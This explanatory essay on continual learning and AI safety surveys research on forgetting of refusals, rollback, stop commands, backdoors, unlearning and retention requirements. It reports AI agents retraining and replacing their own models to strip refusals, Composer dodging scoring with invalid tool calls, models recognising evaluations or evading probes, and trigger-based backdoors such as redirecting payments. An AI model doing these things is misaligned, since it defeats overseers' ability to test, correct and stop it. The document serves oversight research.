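AlphaEdit is designed to change a model in directions that the model's existing knowledge does not use, much as projection methods do during training. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this makes the edits easy to lose, because later training can change those directions freely.

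Edited facts also seem more fragile than facts from pretraining. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared the two in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. After editing, the model still recalled around 80% of other facts, and that share held through four kinds of fine-tuning. Recall of the edited facts was generally lower after fine-tuning and depended on the editing method. Training only the last few layers protected the edited facts as well as the others.

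Both studies were about individual facts. Safety training uses many more examples, and its effects may last longer. Still, a developer can't assume that a correction has survived an update. Each correction needs its own test, which the developer has to rerun after every later change.

### Losing the last word

Developers usually do safety training late in a model's training, so little can overwrite it before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage. If a model keeps learning after release, that later training may reward only success at its users' tasks. The safety training may still last, as most of it did in Plaut's experiment.

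Developers also lose some control over what the model knows. They can leave dangerous material out of the original training data, but the model may learn it later from users or documents. Someone could supply the material one piece at a time, which would be harder to detect than a set of training examples submitted all at once.

A developer who controls the updates can make safety training the last step by adding a little before each release. The essay suggests that this could happen daily. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, objects that the reinforcement learning used to align today's models is too expensive to repeat constantly. A much shorter round of training might be enough, since Yong and Bach needed only 50 examples to preserve refusals. Nobody knows whether that would still work after hundreds of updates.

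Sometimes the agent itself is the last to train the model, as in the laboratory test where a coding agent retrained and replaced its own model. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports that training started by an agent can remove learned refusals. A developer's final round of safety training gives little protection if an agent can train the model again afterwards.

### Stopping the system

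A message telling an agent to stop works only if the agent obeys it, but killing the process, as Summer Yue did with her OpenClaw agent, doesn't require the agent's cooperation. A stop command handled by the surrounding software doesn't depend on the agent's weights either, but an agent that edits this software could remove the command.

If a model stopped obeying orders to halt, people might not notice, because ordinary tasks rarely include such orders. The fine-tuning studies described so far tested refusals, unsafe actions and factual recall, but not whether a model still halts when told to. To test this, evaluators would have to interrupt agents partway through their tasks, including when the tasks are almost finished.

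A power switch stops the agent but does not undo what it has learned. If operators restart it with the same weights and memory, the problem will remain. They also need a way to stop only the learning, so they can examine a version that isn't changing.

### Going back to an earlier version

Restoring only part of an agent can leave the cause of a problem in place. Suppose version 12 has stopped asking before it deletes files and has written a note advising against asking. If operators restore only the weights of version 11, the model will read the note and may follow it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* therefore lists tests for residual influence alongside rollback. If other agents have copied the note, operators will have to repair those agents too, and there is little good evidence on how to do that.

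Harmful instructions can also persist through many versions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes poisoned benchmarks that put unsafe instructions into coding agents. The instructions still affected the agents' descendants after further evolution on clean tasks. Operators would have to return to a version from before the poisoning and retest it in case the rules had changed since.

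Restoring a complete software backup may not be enough to make a robot safe again. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose gripper has been replaced. Its old software may no longer work safely because it was tested with different hardware.

### When testing becomes training

Evaluators can rerun a test when its results are out of date, but Chan points out that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually. Repeated testing is also a problem because a system that learns from everything it does may learn from its tests.

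Suppose an agent refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in a fixed test, and the test conversations then become part of its training data, with good ratings for the refusals. After many updates, it still refuses 95 of those requests but only 60 of 100 new ones of the same kind. The fixed test shows no forgetting, although the agent's refusal rate on similar requests has fallen by about 35 percentage points.

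Testing a copy of the agent and then deleting it would keep the test conversations out of the training data. But test results can still influence learning if developers release only the versions that pass. Over many updates, this favours versions that do well on that test, whether or not they behave well elsewhere. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that a model could also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of evaluations and respond to them more cautiously.

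Composer learned to avoid being scored on tasks it was likely to fail by making invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, such as a badly formed command to read a file, so these failures didn't count against the model. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by treating the invalid calls as negative examples.

Even when a system isn't gaming its tests, passing them may be weak evidence that an update is an improvement. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), the tests used to accept or reject updates agreed with results on new episodes only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Tests a system writes for itself are particularly risky because they can favour a revised version that does worse on a protected evaluation.

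New, secret test questions help with some of these problems. Chan also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model treats two related situations the same way. A self-driving car, for example, should obey traffic laws equally by day and by night, even if those laws have changed since its release. Evaluators could similarly check whether an agent refuses a request both when it looks like a test and when it looks like ordinary work. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied the method to continual learning and that it probably won't be enough alone.

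### Whether internal measurements give earlier warning

Overseers could also look for damage inside the model before its behaviour changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that checking 50 features known to produce refusals would take fewer resources than trying thousands of prompts, and that developers could do it after every batch of updates. It acknowledges that the tools for this do not exist yet.

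A toy experiment from August 2026 gives the idea some support, though the experiment has not been peer reviewed and its main condition had only three runs. An independent researcher trained a small network to do an ordinary task and to refuse certain inputs, then trained it on something unrelated. A monitor tracked the network's internal activity and gradients and raised an alarm if they crossed fixed thresholds.

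In the three runs, refusal ended at steps 210, 2,000 and 300. The refusal margin, which is how much higher the network scored refusing than complying, started at about 10 and fell smoothly in every run. A test of the network's behaviour alone would not have shown this decline until refusal ended.

The monitor raised its alarm at step 60 in every run, before refusal ended. That was too late to catch the loss on the ordinary task, where accuracy had fallen below 90% between steps 10 and 20. The alarm also couldn't be used to predict how long refusal would last, since it came at the same step whether refusal ended 150 steps later or 1,940. In another condition, where the new task used a different vocabulary, the monitor raised the alarm in all three runs, but refusal ended in only one. The margin had still fallen by about 36%, so the false alarms did reflect some internal damage.

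Results from larger models are consistent with early internal change, but they don't test whether it could serve as an alarm. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the weights changed a lot before the safety score collapsed. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) finds that the internal direction associated with refusal drifts throughout fine-tuning in three language models, with the largest shift near the start.

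Internal monitors can also become unreliable after a model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read safety-related information from the internal activity of two models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

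Fine-tuning caused big drops in 43% to 54% of cases, while quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, caused them in only 1% to 3%. Probes for private information had big drops most often, in 57% of cases across all updates, compared with 8% for probes related to refusal. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast between fine-tuning and quantization.

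The updated models still contained most of the information, but in a different direction. In a follow-up, Duan repaired all 111 probes that needed it by realigning the models' internal activity, without new labelled examples. A developer may therefore be able to keep probes working by repeating this realignment after each update.

A probe may keep working after the model has lost the safety behaviour. Duan's refusal probes learned to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that looked unsafe, and the models Yong and Bach studied could still recognise harmful requests after they had stopped refusing them. Overseers need to measure whatever turns that recognition into a refusal, as the margin did in the toy experiment. They also need to keep the measurement out of training, or the model may learn to satisfy the probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*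 (2026), models trained against a fixed probe evaded it by shifting their internal activity.

### What overseers gain

Continual learning could make some parts of oversight easier. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that overseers can inspect memories stored in plain language as well as an agent's reasoning and actions. They could find a note that recommends skipping approval and delete it before the agent acts on it. With a frozen model, they might notice the same tendency only after a failure.

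Corrections could also reach users sooner. If an agent misunderstands a new kind of request, its developer could retrain it on that case instead of waiting months for the next model or adding another line to its instructions. Composer's five-hour cycle shows that fast releases are possible, but a method that teaches new skills quickly may not work as well for safety behaviour.

An agent with a detailed memory may also give better explanations of what it did. Some developers remove a model's reasoning from its context once it has answered, so the model may lack what it needs to explain an earlier decision. A lasting record would help if the agent reported it honestly.

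## Whether forgetting can remove unwanted behaviour

Forgetting might also be useful. If training on programming problems can make a model lose its refusals, other training might make it lose a tendency to lie or to write insecure code. An agent that kept learning could then shed its faults without anyone having to find them. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. New training changes the weights that the bad behaviour depends on.
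2. If the behaviour stops appearing in tests, it is gone.
3. The behaviour that people want survives the same training.
4. Further training therefore makes the model safer.

Backdoors are a hard case for this argument. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. For example, an agent might handle payments normally but send money to an attacker when its instructions give the user's location as Reykjavik.

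### Why a rare trigger protects bad behaviour

Training corrects only the errors it encounters. If a share p of the training examples contains the trigger, then

average gradient = (1 − p) × gradient on ordinary examples + p × gradient on triggered examples

When p is zero, the second term vanishes and nothing in the training corrects the backdoor. Interference can still damage the backdoor, but only if the ordinary examples use weights that it depends on.

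Tests miss rare triggers for the same reason. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) made this problem widely known. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), triggered behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke that behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

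A newer paper, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), tested whether ordinary training makes a model forget its backdoors. The researchers put backdoors into six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and then, as a control, trained the models on ordinary web text for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the backdoors worked as well afterwards as before. This was a fairly gentle test, since installing the backdoors took 50 steps and the researchers chose a low learning rate partly to limit forgetting. Longer training might have weakened the backdoors.

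### What a second backdoor does to the first

Huang and colleagues studied a defender who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger. The defender installs a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. The researchers tried this on Qwen3-8B, working as an agent on simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. The second backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 attempts, with these effects on the first:

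| Outcome for the first backdoor | Cases |
|---|---|
| Erased: its action stopped | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model recognised the trigger but no longer performed the original action | 19 |
| Weakened | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

"Erased" here describes only the model's behaviour, and the basis for that behaviour may remain in the weights. In eight of the 19 rerouted cases, the first trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. The researchers drew both actions from the same list of harmful ones, such as deleting files or transferring money, so the first trigger still led to harmful behaviour in these cases. A real defender would need to choose a harmless action for the second backdoor.

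The first backdoor never persisted when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two locations. This may partly reflect how the experiment measured recognition. The models had learned to announce each trigger with a phrase, which a model with a real backdoor would be unlikely to do, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase.

In the next stage, the researchers trained the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. The first backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Many of these backdoors had already stopped working before this stage, so it doesn't account for all 35 results. Huang and colleagues do report, however, that few backdoors remained across the study.

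A model that stopped taking the harmful action could still have the backdoor. In one repaired model, the researchers found traces of the original trigger's meaning in the middle layers, although the output was normal. Some other models learned to recognise the second trigger and refuse to act on it, but they still recognised it every time, which suggests that the backdoor was suppressed rather than erased.

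It is also hard to predict which backdoors will survive. Huang and colleagues retaught five that had persisted, using examples from a different model. Both versions worked every time at first, but a second round of training removed four of the five new ones. Backdoors also survived more often when a model had several. Adding another to a model that already had two to four erased only 36% of the originals.

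The main comparison does not include further training on harmless examples alone, so it can't separate the effect of installing a second backdoor from that of training the agent for longer.

### Removing unknown backdoors by removing known ones

Bouger and colleagues asked a similar question about backdoors already in the same model. They used eight backdoors, which made the model switch to French or German, write something positive or negative, give its name as Bob or Alice, or write entirely in capitals or lower case. Three rare words triggered each one. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on web text in which 1% of the samples contained the backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation.

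In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation also suppressed the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor barely affected it. Removing other kinds of backdoor nearly always left the Bob and Alice backdoors in place, perhaps because these two produce a fixed sentence instead of changing how the model writes.

To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the activity of each component of the model. For two removals i and j, they calculated

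distance = Σ |d_i(c) − d_j(c)|

Here d_i(c) is the average change that removal i makes to component c on inputs containing a given trigger, and the sum runs over all components. If removing one backdoor changed the model in nearly the same way as removing another, it usually suppressed both. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between this distance and the success rate of the surviving backdoors averaged 0.93.

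This supports the first premise only when the new training is close enough to the training that would remove the backdoor directly. But calculating that distance requires knowing the backdoor's trigger and having a successful removal to compare with, and a defender who had both would not need the method.

The backdoors may also have been unusually easy to remove together because their triggers all had the same form, so a model could learn to ignore any odd string of three words. When the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They point out that removing one of these two backdoors had also had little effect on the other when both used ordinary triggers, so the test is weak evidence about triggers of different forms in general.

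### Bad behaviour that survives in particular contexts

A model can develop something like a backdoor without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies for emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from narrow training to unrelated subjects. All three worked well on the usual test questions, but the bad behaviour often returned when a question resembled the bad training data.

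For the first remedy, the researchers trained on insecure code mixed with examples of a helpful, harmless assistant. For the second, they trained on the insecure code first and the harmless examples afterwards. They then asked the models eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python text. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

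| Training | Model | Ordinary questions (%) | With the coding format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Mixed, 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| Mixed, 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| Mixed, 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1 | 43.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |

The last row is the most relevant to forgetting because the harmless training came second. That training removed nearly all the bad behaviour, even with the coding format. The remaining 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, mostly from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no bad answers. Later training can therefore remove much of an unwanted behaviour, at least when developers know about the problem and supply thousands of good examples.

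Mixing the data left much more of the unwanted behaviour in place. The model could learn two habits at once, one for code and one for conversation, and ordinary questions triggered only the second. The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

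The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for or excuses the bad behaviour. The model is meant to connect the behaviour with the instruction and not show it otherwise. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without the instruction, but did so almost every time with it. Some also gave that name when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but uses similar words.

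Training a model on its own answers helped in some cases but was not a complete solution. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When it was later given the same prompt, about 12% of its answers were misaligned if it had been trained on its own answers, compared with about 22% if the training answers came from another model.

These results count against the second premise. An evaluator who asked only the ordinary questions would have passed most of these models.

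### Whether good behaviour outlasts bad

Training changes whatever weights reduce the loss, whether they support a fault or a safeguard, so which behaviours are lost depends on their overlap with the new material. Untargeted training could remove a model's refusals and leave a backdoor in place, because requests for malware resemble ordinary programming requests, while a backdoor with an unusual trigger has less in common with ordinary text.

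The backdoor studies offer only partial reassurance. Bouger and colleagues' removals lowered scores on three general tests by less than a point compared with their control run. In Huang and colleagues' study, training the agent to ignore the second trigger reduced its success at ordinary tasks by about four percentage points on average. Installing a backdoor was riskier, since two of seven installations at that study's default learning rate left the agent able to complete at most 4% of its ordinary tasks. Neither study tested whether models kept refusing harmful requests.

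### Deliberate unlearning

Machine unlearning is training designed to remove particular knowledge or abilities. It differs from accidental forgetting in having a target and, usually, some protection for everything else. One simple method minimises

total loss = loss on material to keep − loss on material to forget

Because of the minus sign, training rewards the model for getting worse at the second kind of material. Other methods make the model's answers on that material random, or scramble its internal activity when it processes it.

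Unlearning methods often do well until someone retrains the model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes a test on WMDP, a benchmark of questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Fine-tuning for 200 steps restored nearly all the biology performance that had been removed, and none of the unlearning methods tested withstood it.

*BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that beat seven others on one test of whether a model still revealed facts it was supposed to forget. The method did badly after the model was retrained for one round on those facts, but the retraining could have taught them again, so the result doesn't show that they remained in the model after unlearning.

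A better test retrains the model on part of the removed material and checks whether it recovers the rest, much as Zheng and colleagues did with their invented birthdays. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which leading methods had recovery rates above 88%. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), unlearning reduced accuracy to below 40%, compared with 35% for guessing. After one pass of retraining on similar but different material, most models' accuracy was back above 45%. With the paper's proposed method, accuracy stayed below 40% after five passes.

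*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports the best recent result, using a model that never saw the removed material as a comparison. The researchers retrained each unlearned model on a tenth of that material and measured how easily a few opening words of an answer brought out the rest. The best variant stayed close to the comparison model. This is good evidence of deeper removal, but only against that amount of retraining.

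Unlearned knowledge can return even when nobody attacks the model. In *BLUR* (2025), models that had unlearned material from biology articles regained some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general text. The unlearning was itself recent training, so later training could undo it, just as it undoes refusals. Forgetting can therefore bring back a removed fault in a system that keeps learning.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

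Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's outputs can reveal very little about what it still knows. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another with the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same next-word probabilities as the English-only one, on both Korean and English text, until the two models' probabilities matched almost perfectly.

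When the researchers trained both models on Korean again, the bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened with models that had learned multiplication and division. A model can thus behave almost exactly as if it had never learned a skill and still keep much of what the skill requires.

Lee and colleagues also distilled the English-only model, meaning that they trained a second model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the first, the teacher. The student started from random weights and learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The result was largely the same when the teacher had learned Korean and then unlearned it by an ordinary method. The student picked up the teacher's behaviour but not the knowledge hidden in its weights. In the best cases, it relearned the unwanted material about as slowly as a model trained without it.

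Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing it by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. More damage slowed relearning but required more computing power to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power that retraining took.

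The evidence is weaker for realistic models. On Gemma 2 2B, the method slowed how quickly the model regained the knowledge tested by WMDP, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between removal and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they used too little distillation data, only 0.015% of the amount used in the original training.

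Distillation might remove some backdoors too, since a student can't copy a response it never sees. But a rare safety behaviour, such as halting on command, could disappear the same way unless the developer included examples of it. Lee and colleagues did not test either possibility. Distillation can also pass a backdoor on. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a student learned one because an attacker had tampered with its teacher's observations.

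### Leaving the material out

An alternative to making a model forget something is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out documents related to dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list, which was 8% to 10% of the documents. The filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general abilities.

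The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material, using 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected after training. In earlier work, safeguards added after training usually failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on harmful topics.

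Replacing the missing facts with false ones did not help. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite biology papers to include errors, then added the altered papers to the training data. The filtered models became slightly slower to learn the real material, but fine-tuning on the false papers often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect that text in the style of biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test questions.

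Filtering prevents learning, so it cannot fix a fault discovered after training. It also suits knowledge better than habits, because a tendency such as skipping approval may not come from any particular set of documents. Filtering only keeps knowledge out of the model's weights, and the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when it was in the context. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when the models were fine-tuned and then tested with the passage supplied.

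That limit matters for agents with memory or internet access. An agent could look up the missing material, use it in a task and later train on its record of that task, which would put the knowledge in its weights.

### When a system removes its own faults

In all these experiments, people chose the fault, the training data and the tests. A system that repairs itself might choose all three. The experiments did not test this directly, but their results suggest two ways it could go wrong.

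A system that removes a fault may relearn it from the same environment. Suppose an agent trains on customers' ratings and starts granting unreasonable refunds, as the one in Shao and colleagues' simulation did. It detects the habit and trains itself to stop, but it keeps learning from the same ratings. Refunds still earn high scores, so the habit is likely to return. If the habit first took 200 updates to develop and most of the learning survived, it might need only 20 the second time. At one update every five hours, that is about four days instead of six weeks. A lasting repair would also have to change the ratings or how the agent learns from them.

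The system may also unintentionally hide the fault from its own tests. Suppose 20 of 100 possible repairs remove a fault completely, while the other 80 confine it to coding tasks. If the system tests only with general questions, all 100 pass. If it then chooses among them at random, it will leave the fault in place four times out of five. Further attempts with the same questions won't help, because those questions don't distinguish the two kinds of repair.

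Outside testers are more likely to find the fault if they use cues from the training data that caused it, as Dubiński and colleagues did with code and fishing. This requires a record of that data, which a system that generates its own training material may not keep. The testers could also run a relearning test, though few developers will have a comparison model that never had the fault.

If unlearning wears off, developers can repeat it. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* shows that reapplying the original unlearning change to a model's weights after fine-tuning still reduced its performance on the biology questions, even when the model had been fine-tuned on the forgotten material. This takes little enough compute to do after every update, but only someone who controls the weights at that point can do it, and a system that updates its own weights could skip the step.

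## What a retention requirement would have to specify

Since a self-modifying system could skip a protective step, a developer or regulator might set a standard for the result instead. A retention requirement is a rule that named behaviours must still meet a stated standard after every change, with a stated consequence if they do not. For every protected behaviour i,

s_i(θ_0) − s_i(θ_t) ≤ ε_i

Here θ_0 is the reference version, a fixed version that evaluators tested, and θ_t is the system after t changes. Both cover the whole agent, including its weights, memory, tools and workflow. The score s_i measures how well a version does on the test for behaviour i, and ε_i is the largest drop the rule allows. The left side is the earlier measure of forgetting, but now a deleted note or line of code can also cause the drop.

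The formula leaves several things for the rule's author to fill in. For a coding agent, a complete version might look like this:

| Clause | Example |
|---|---|
| Protected behaviour | Asks before deleting any file it did not create |
| Measure | Share of test tasks in which it asks and waits for the answer |
| Reference version | The version evaluators approved, saved with its memory, tools and instructions |
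| Allowed loss | One percentage point |
| Timing | Before any change goes into use |
| Test holder | An outside evaluator who reports only "pass" or "fail" |
| On failure | The agent returns to a version that passes the current tests, or stops |

### Choosing the behaviours and the allowed loss

A retention requirement protects only the behaviours it lists. Refusals are the easiest to test, but if the list contained only refusals, an agent could stop obeying orders to halt and still comply. The list also needs to include ordinary tasks, because an agent that asked permission before every action would get a perfect score for asking before deletions but be too cumbersome to use.

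Applying the limit to each behaviour separately prevents an improvement in one from hiding a loss in another. The evaluator also has to test the agent as people use it, including its memory, because stored strategies made Shao and colleagues' coding agent refuse far fewer malware requests. The rule applies whether the missing refusals were erased, inaccessible or suppressed, though the cause affects the repair.

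A small allowed loss can permit a lot of harm. If an agent asks for approval before 99% of deletions, a drop to 98% doubles the number it makes without asking. At 10,000 deletions a day, that is 100 more unapproved deletions each day. For some behaviours, such as stopping when told, the allowed loss should probably be zero.

A retention requirement would also have to set a minimum score for each behaviour, because a limit on loss doesn't ensure that the reference version was good enough. If that version refused only 60% of harmful requests, every successor could refuse 60% and still meet the limit.

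### Why the reference version must stay fixed

Suppose a rule lets each update reduce the refusal rate by 0.5% of the previous version's rate. The reference version refuses 99% of harmful requests. After 100 updates that each use the full allowance, the rate is

0.99 × 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60

Every update complied with the rule, yet the system now refuses only about 60% of harmful requests. At Composer's fastest pace, the decline would take about three weeks. If the 0.5% allowance were measured against the reference version instead, the refusal rate could never fall below 0.99 × 0.995, or about 98.5%.

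A fixed reference also makes gradual losses easier to detect. A drop from 99% to 98.5% after one update is hard to distinguish from chance unless the test is very large, but a cumulative drop from 99% to 90% is obvious. Comparing each version with the one before it still helps identify which update caused the loss.

The developer has to keep a working copy of the reference version, not just its scores. Evaluators need to put any new questions to both that version and the current one. Otherwise they would be comparing scores from different tests, the mistake that kept unsafe programs running in the experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

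### How many tests it takes

If a system fails a proportion p of requests, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n tests with no failures, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim then requires roughly 4,700 tests in total.

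The tests must be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of ten requests do not count as 3,000 tests. The bound also applies only to the kinds of request the tests sample, so it gives little assurance about a backdoor with a rare trigger.

Running 3,000 tests on each of 20 protected behaviours takes 60,000 tests per version. Composer at its fastest produces almost five versions a day, which would mean nearly 300,000 tests a day. Each of the 20 bounds would still have a 5% chance of being wrong. An evaluator who wanted 95% confidence in all of them together would need about 6,000 tests per behaviour.

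For many behaviours, the reference version will also fail some tests, so the evaluator has to estimate the difference between the two versions' scores. With 100 tests of each version, the standard error of the difference between a 99% score and a 98% score is about 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the one-point drop. With 3,000 tests of each, it is about 0.3 points. The rule should also specify who has the burden of proof. If the evaluator has to prove a loss, a developer gains by running small tests. If the developer has to prove that any loss is within the limit, some good versions will fail small tests, which gives the developer a reason to run larger ones.

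### What happens when evaluators reuse tests

Reusing the same tests saves a lot of work, but it weakens the bound by an amount that depends on what the developer and the system learn from the results.

Suppose an outside evaluator keeps the tests secret, reports only "pass" or "fail", and halts all updates at the first failure. A version with failure rate p passes by luck with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that any of k such versions passes is therefore at most k(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

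p ≈ ln(20k)/n

For 100 versions, the bound is about 7.6/n, so one secret set of 7,600 tests is enough to bound all of them at 0.1%.

This calculation no longer works if the developer can see the questions. A version that fails 1% of requests would fail about 30 of 3,000 tests. Suppose the developer trains it on those 30 and nothing else improves. The new version would pass all 3,000 tests, which would normally bound its failure rate at 0.1%, but it would still fail about 1% of new requests. This could also happen by accident if the test conversations entered the system's training data.

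This is the main reason for having someone other than the developer hold the tests. The agent must not have access to them either, or to the program that scores them.

### Timing and consequences

Testing each change before it goes into use prevents a bad version from reaching anyone, but an agent that adds notes to its memory after every task can't run thousands of tests each time. It could collect new notes during the day and start using them only after an overnight test. Context compaction can't wait that long, so the software would have to restore the rules automatically after each compaction.

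Evaluators also need to retest when something outside the agent changes, as the permission service did in the experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

The obvious response to a failed test is to halt updates and return to an earlier version that passes. If no version passes, the operator may have to stop the system. Stopping an agent that sorts email is simple enough, but stopping software that monitors hospital patients could be dangerous, so the operator needs a safe substitute ready. The rule also has to specify who can authorise an exception, because it isn't binding if the developer can waive a failed test to meet a release date.

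### SAHOO, a worked proposal

In March 2026, *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues) tested a system with several of these parts. Qwen3-8B answers a question, then software evaluates the answer and prompts the model for a better one. The prompt lists any constraints the answer broke, such as a ban on invented facts. This can continue for up to 20 cycles.

The software compares each new answer with the model's first one, using a weighted average called the Goal Drift Index:

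GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

Semantic drift is the change in an answer's meaning, estimated from the model's internal representation of the text. Distributional drift is how far recent answers have moved as a group. Structural drift is the change in length and format, and lexical drift is the change in word choice. The researchers set the weights and the limit of 0.44 using 18 calibration tasks and human judgements of which answers had drifted.

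Besides the index, the process measures the share of constraints that the answer satisfies and the regression risk, which is the estimated chance that the next answer will be clearly worse than the best one so far. The process stops if drift or regression risk crosses its limit, if an answer satisfies none of the constraints, or if quality stops changing.

The main experiment used 63 tasks of each type, with quality scored from 0 to 1:

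| Type of task | Quality, first → final | Average drift | Constraints satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 → 0.795 | 0.320 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 → 0.805 | 0.330 | 100 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 → 0.704 | 0.354 | 98.7 |

All 170 broken constraints were in the truthfulness tasks, and 91 were fabrications. Truthfulness also improved least. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that making answers more fluent may increase the risk of invented facts.

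The design's best feature is that it measures drift from the starting point, so small changes can't accumulate unnoticed. Sahoo and colleagues chose this to stop short-term variation from masking a long-term trend.

The experiment is weak evidence about forgetting, though. The model's weights never changed, since each improvement came from a new prompt. Sahoo and colleagues also never ran the experiment without the safeguards, so they can't tell how much drift their method prevented, although they say unmonitored self-improvement would probably drift more.

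The index also measures change rather than safety, so an answer that goes from wrong to right counts as drift. Because the index is an average, low scores on some measures can hide a high score on another. Semantic drift, for example, runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.38, so an answer with the maximum semantic drift would score only 0.38 if the other three measures stayed at zero, which is below the limit of 0.44. In practice the other measures would probably rise too, but a retention requirement avoids the problem by setting a separate limit for each behaviour.

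The rule for constraints is also too lenient, because it stops the process only when an answer satisfies none of them. An answer that broke nine out of ten constraints could go on to the next cycle.

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged, 173 of 189, as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. Only the second is correct. It also reports a ratio of quality gained to drift of 0.671 for programming, but the averages in the table give (0.795 − 0.672)/0.320, or about 0.38.

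Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge two larger limits. If the first version of the system is already misaligned, the index measures distance from a bad starting point. They also did not test the index on a system that tries to evade it. They call their method necessary but insufficient.

### Four policy ideas

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four ways to govern systems that learn after deployment: drift limits, update logs, a separation between stable and changeable parts, and continuous certification. It says that none is fully developed.

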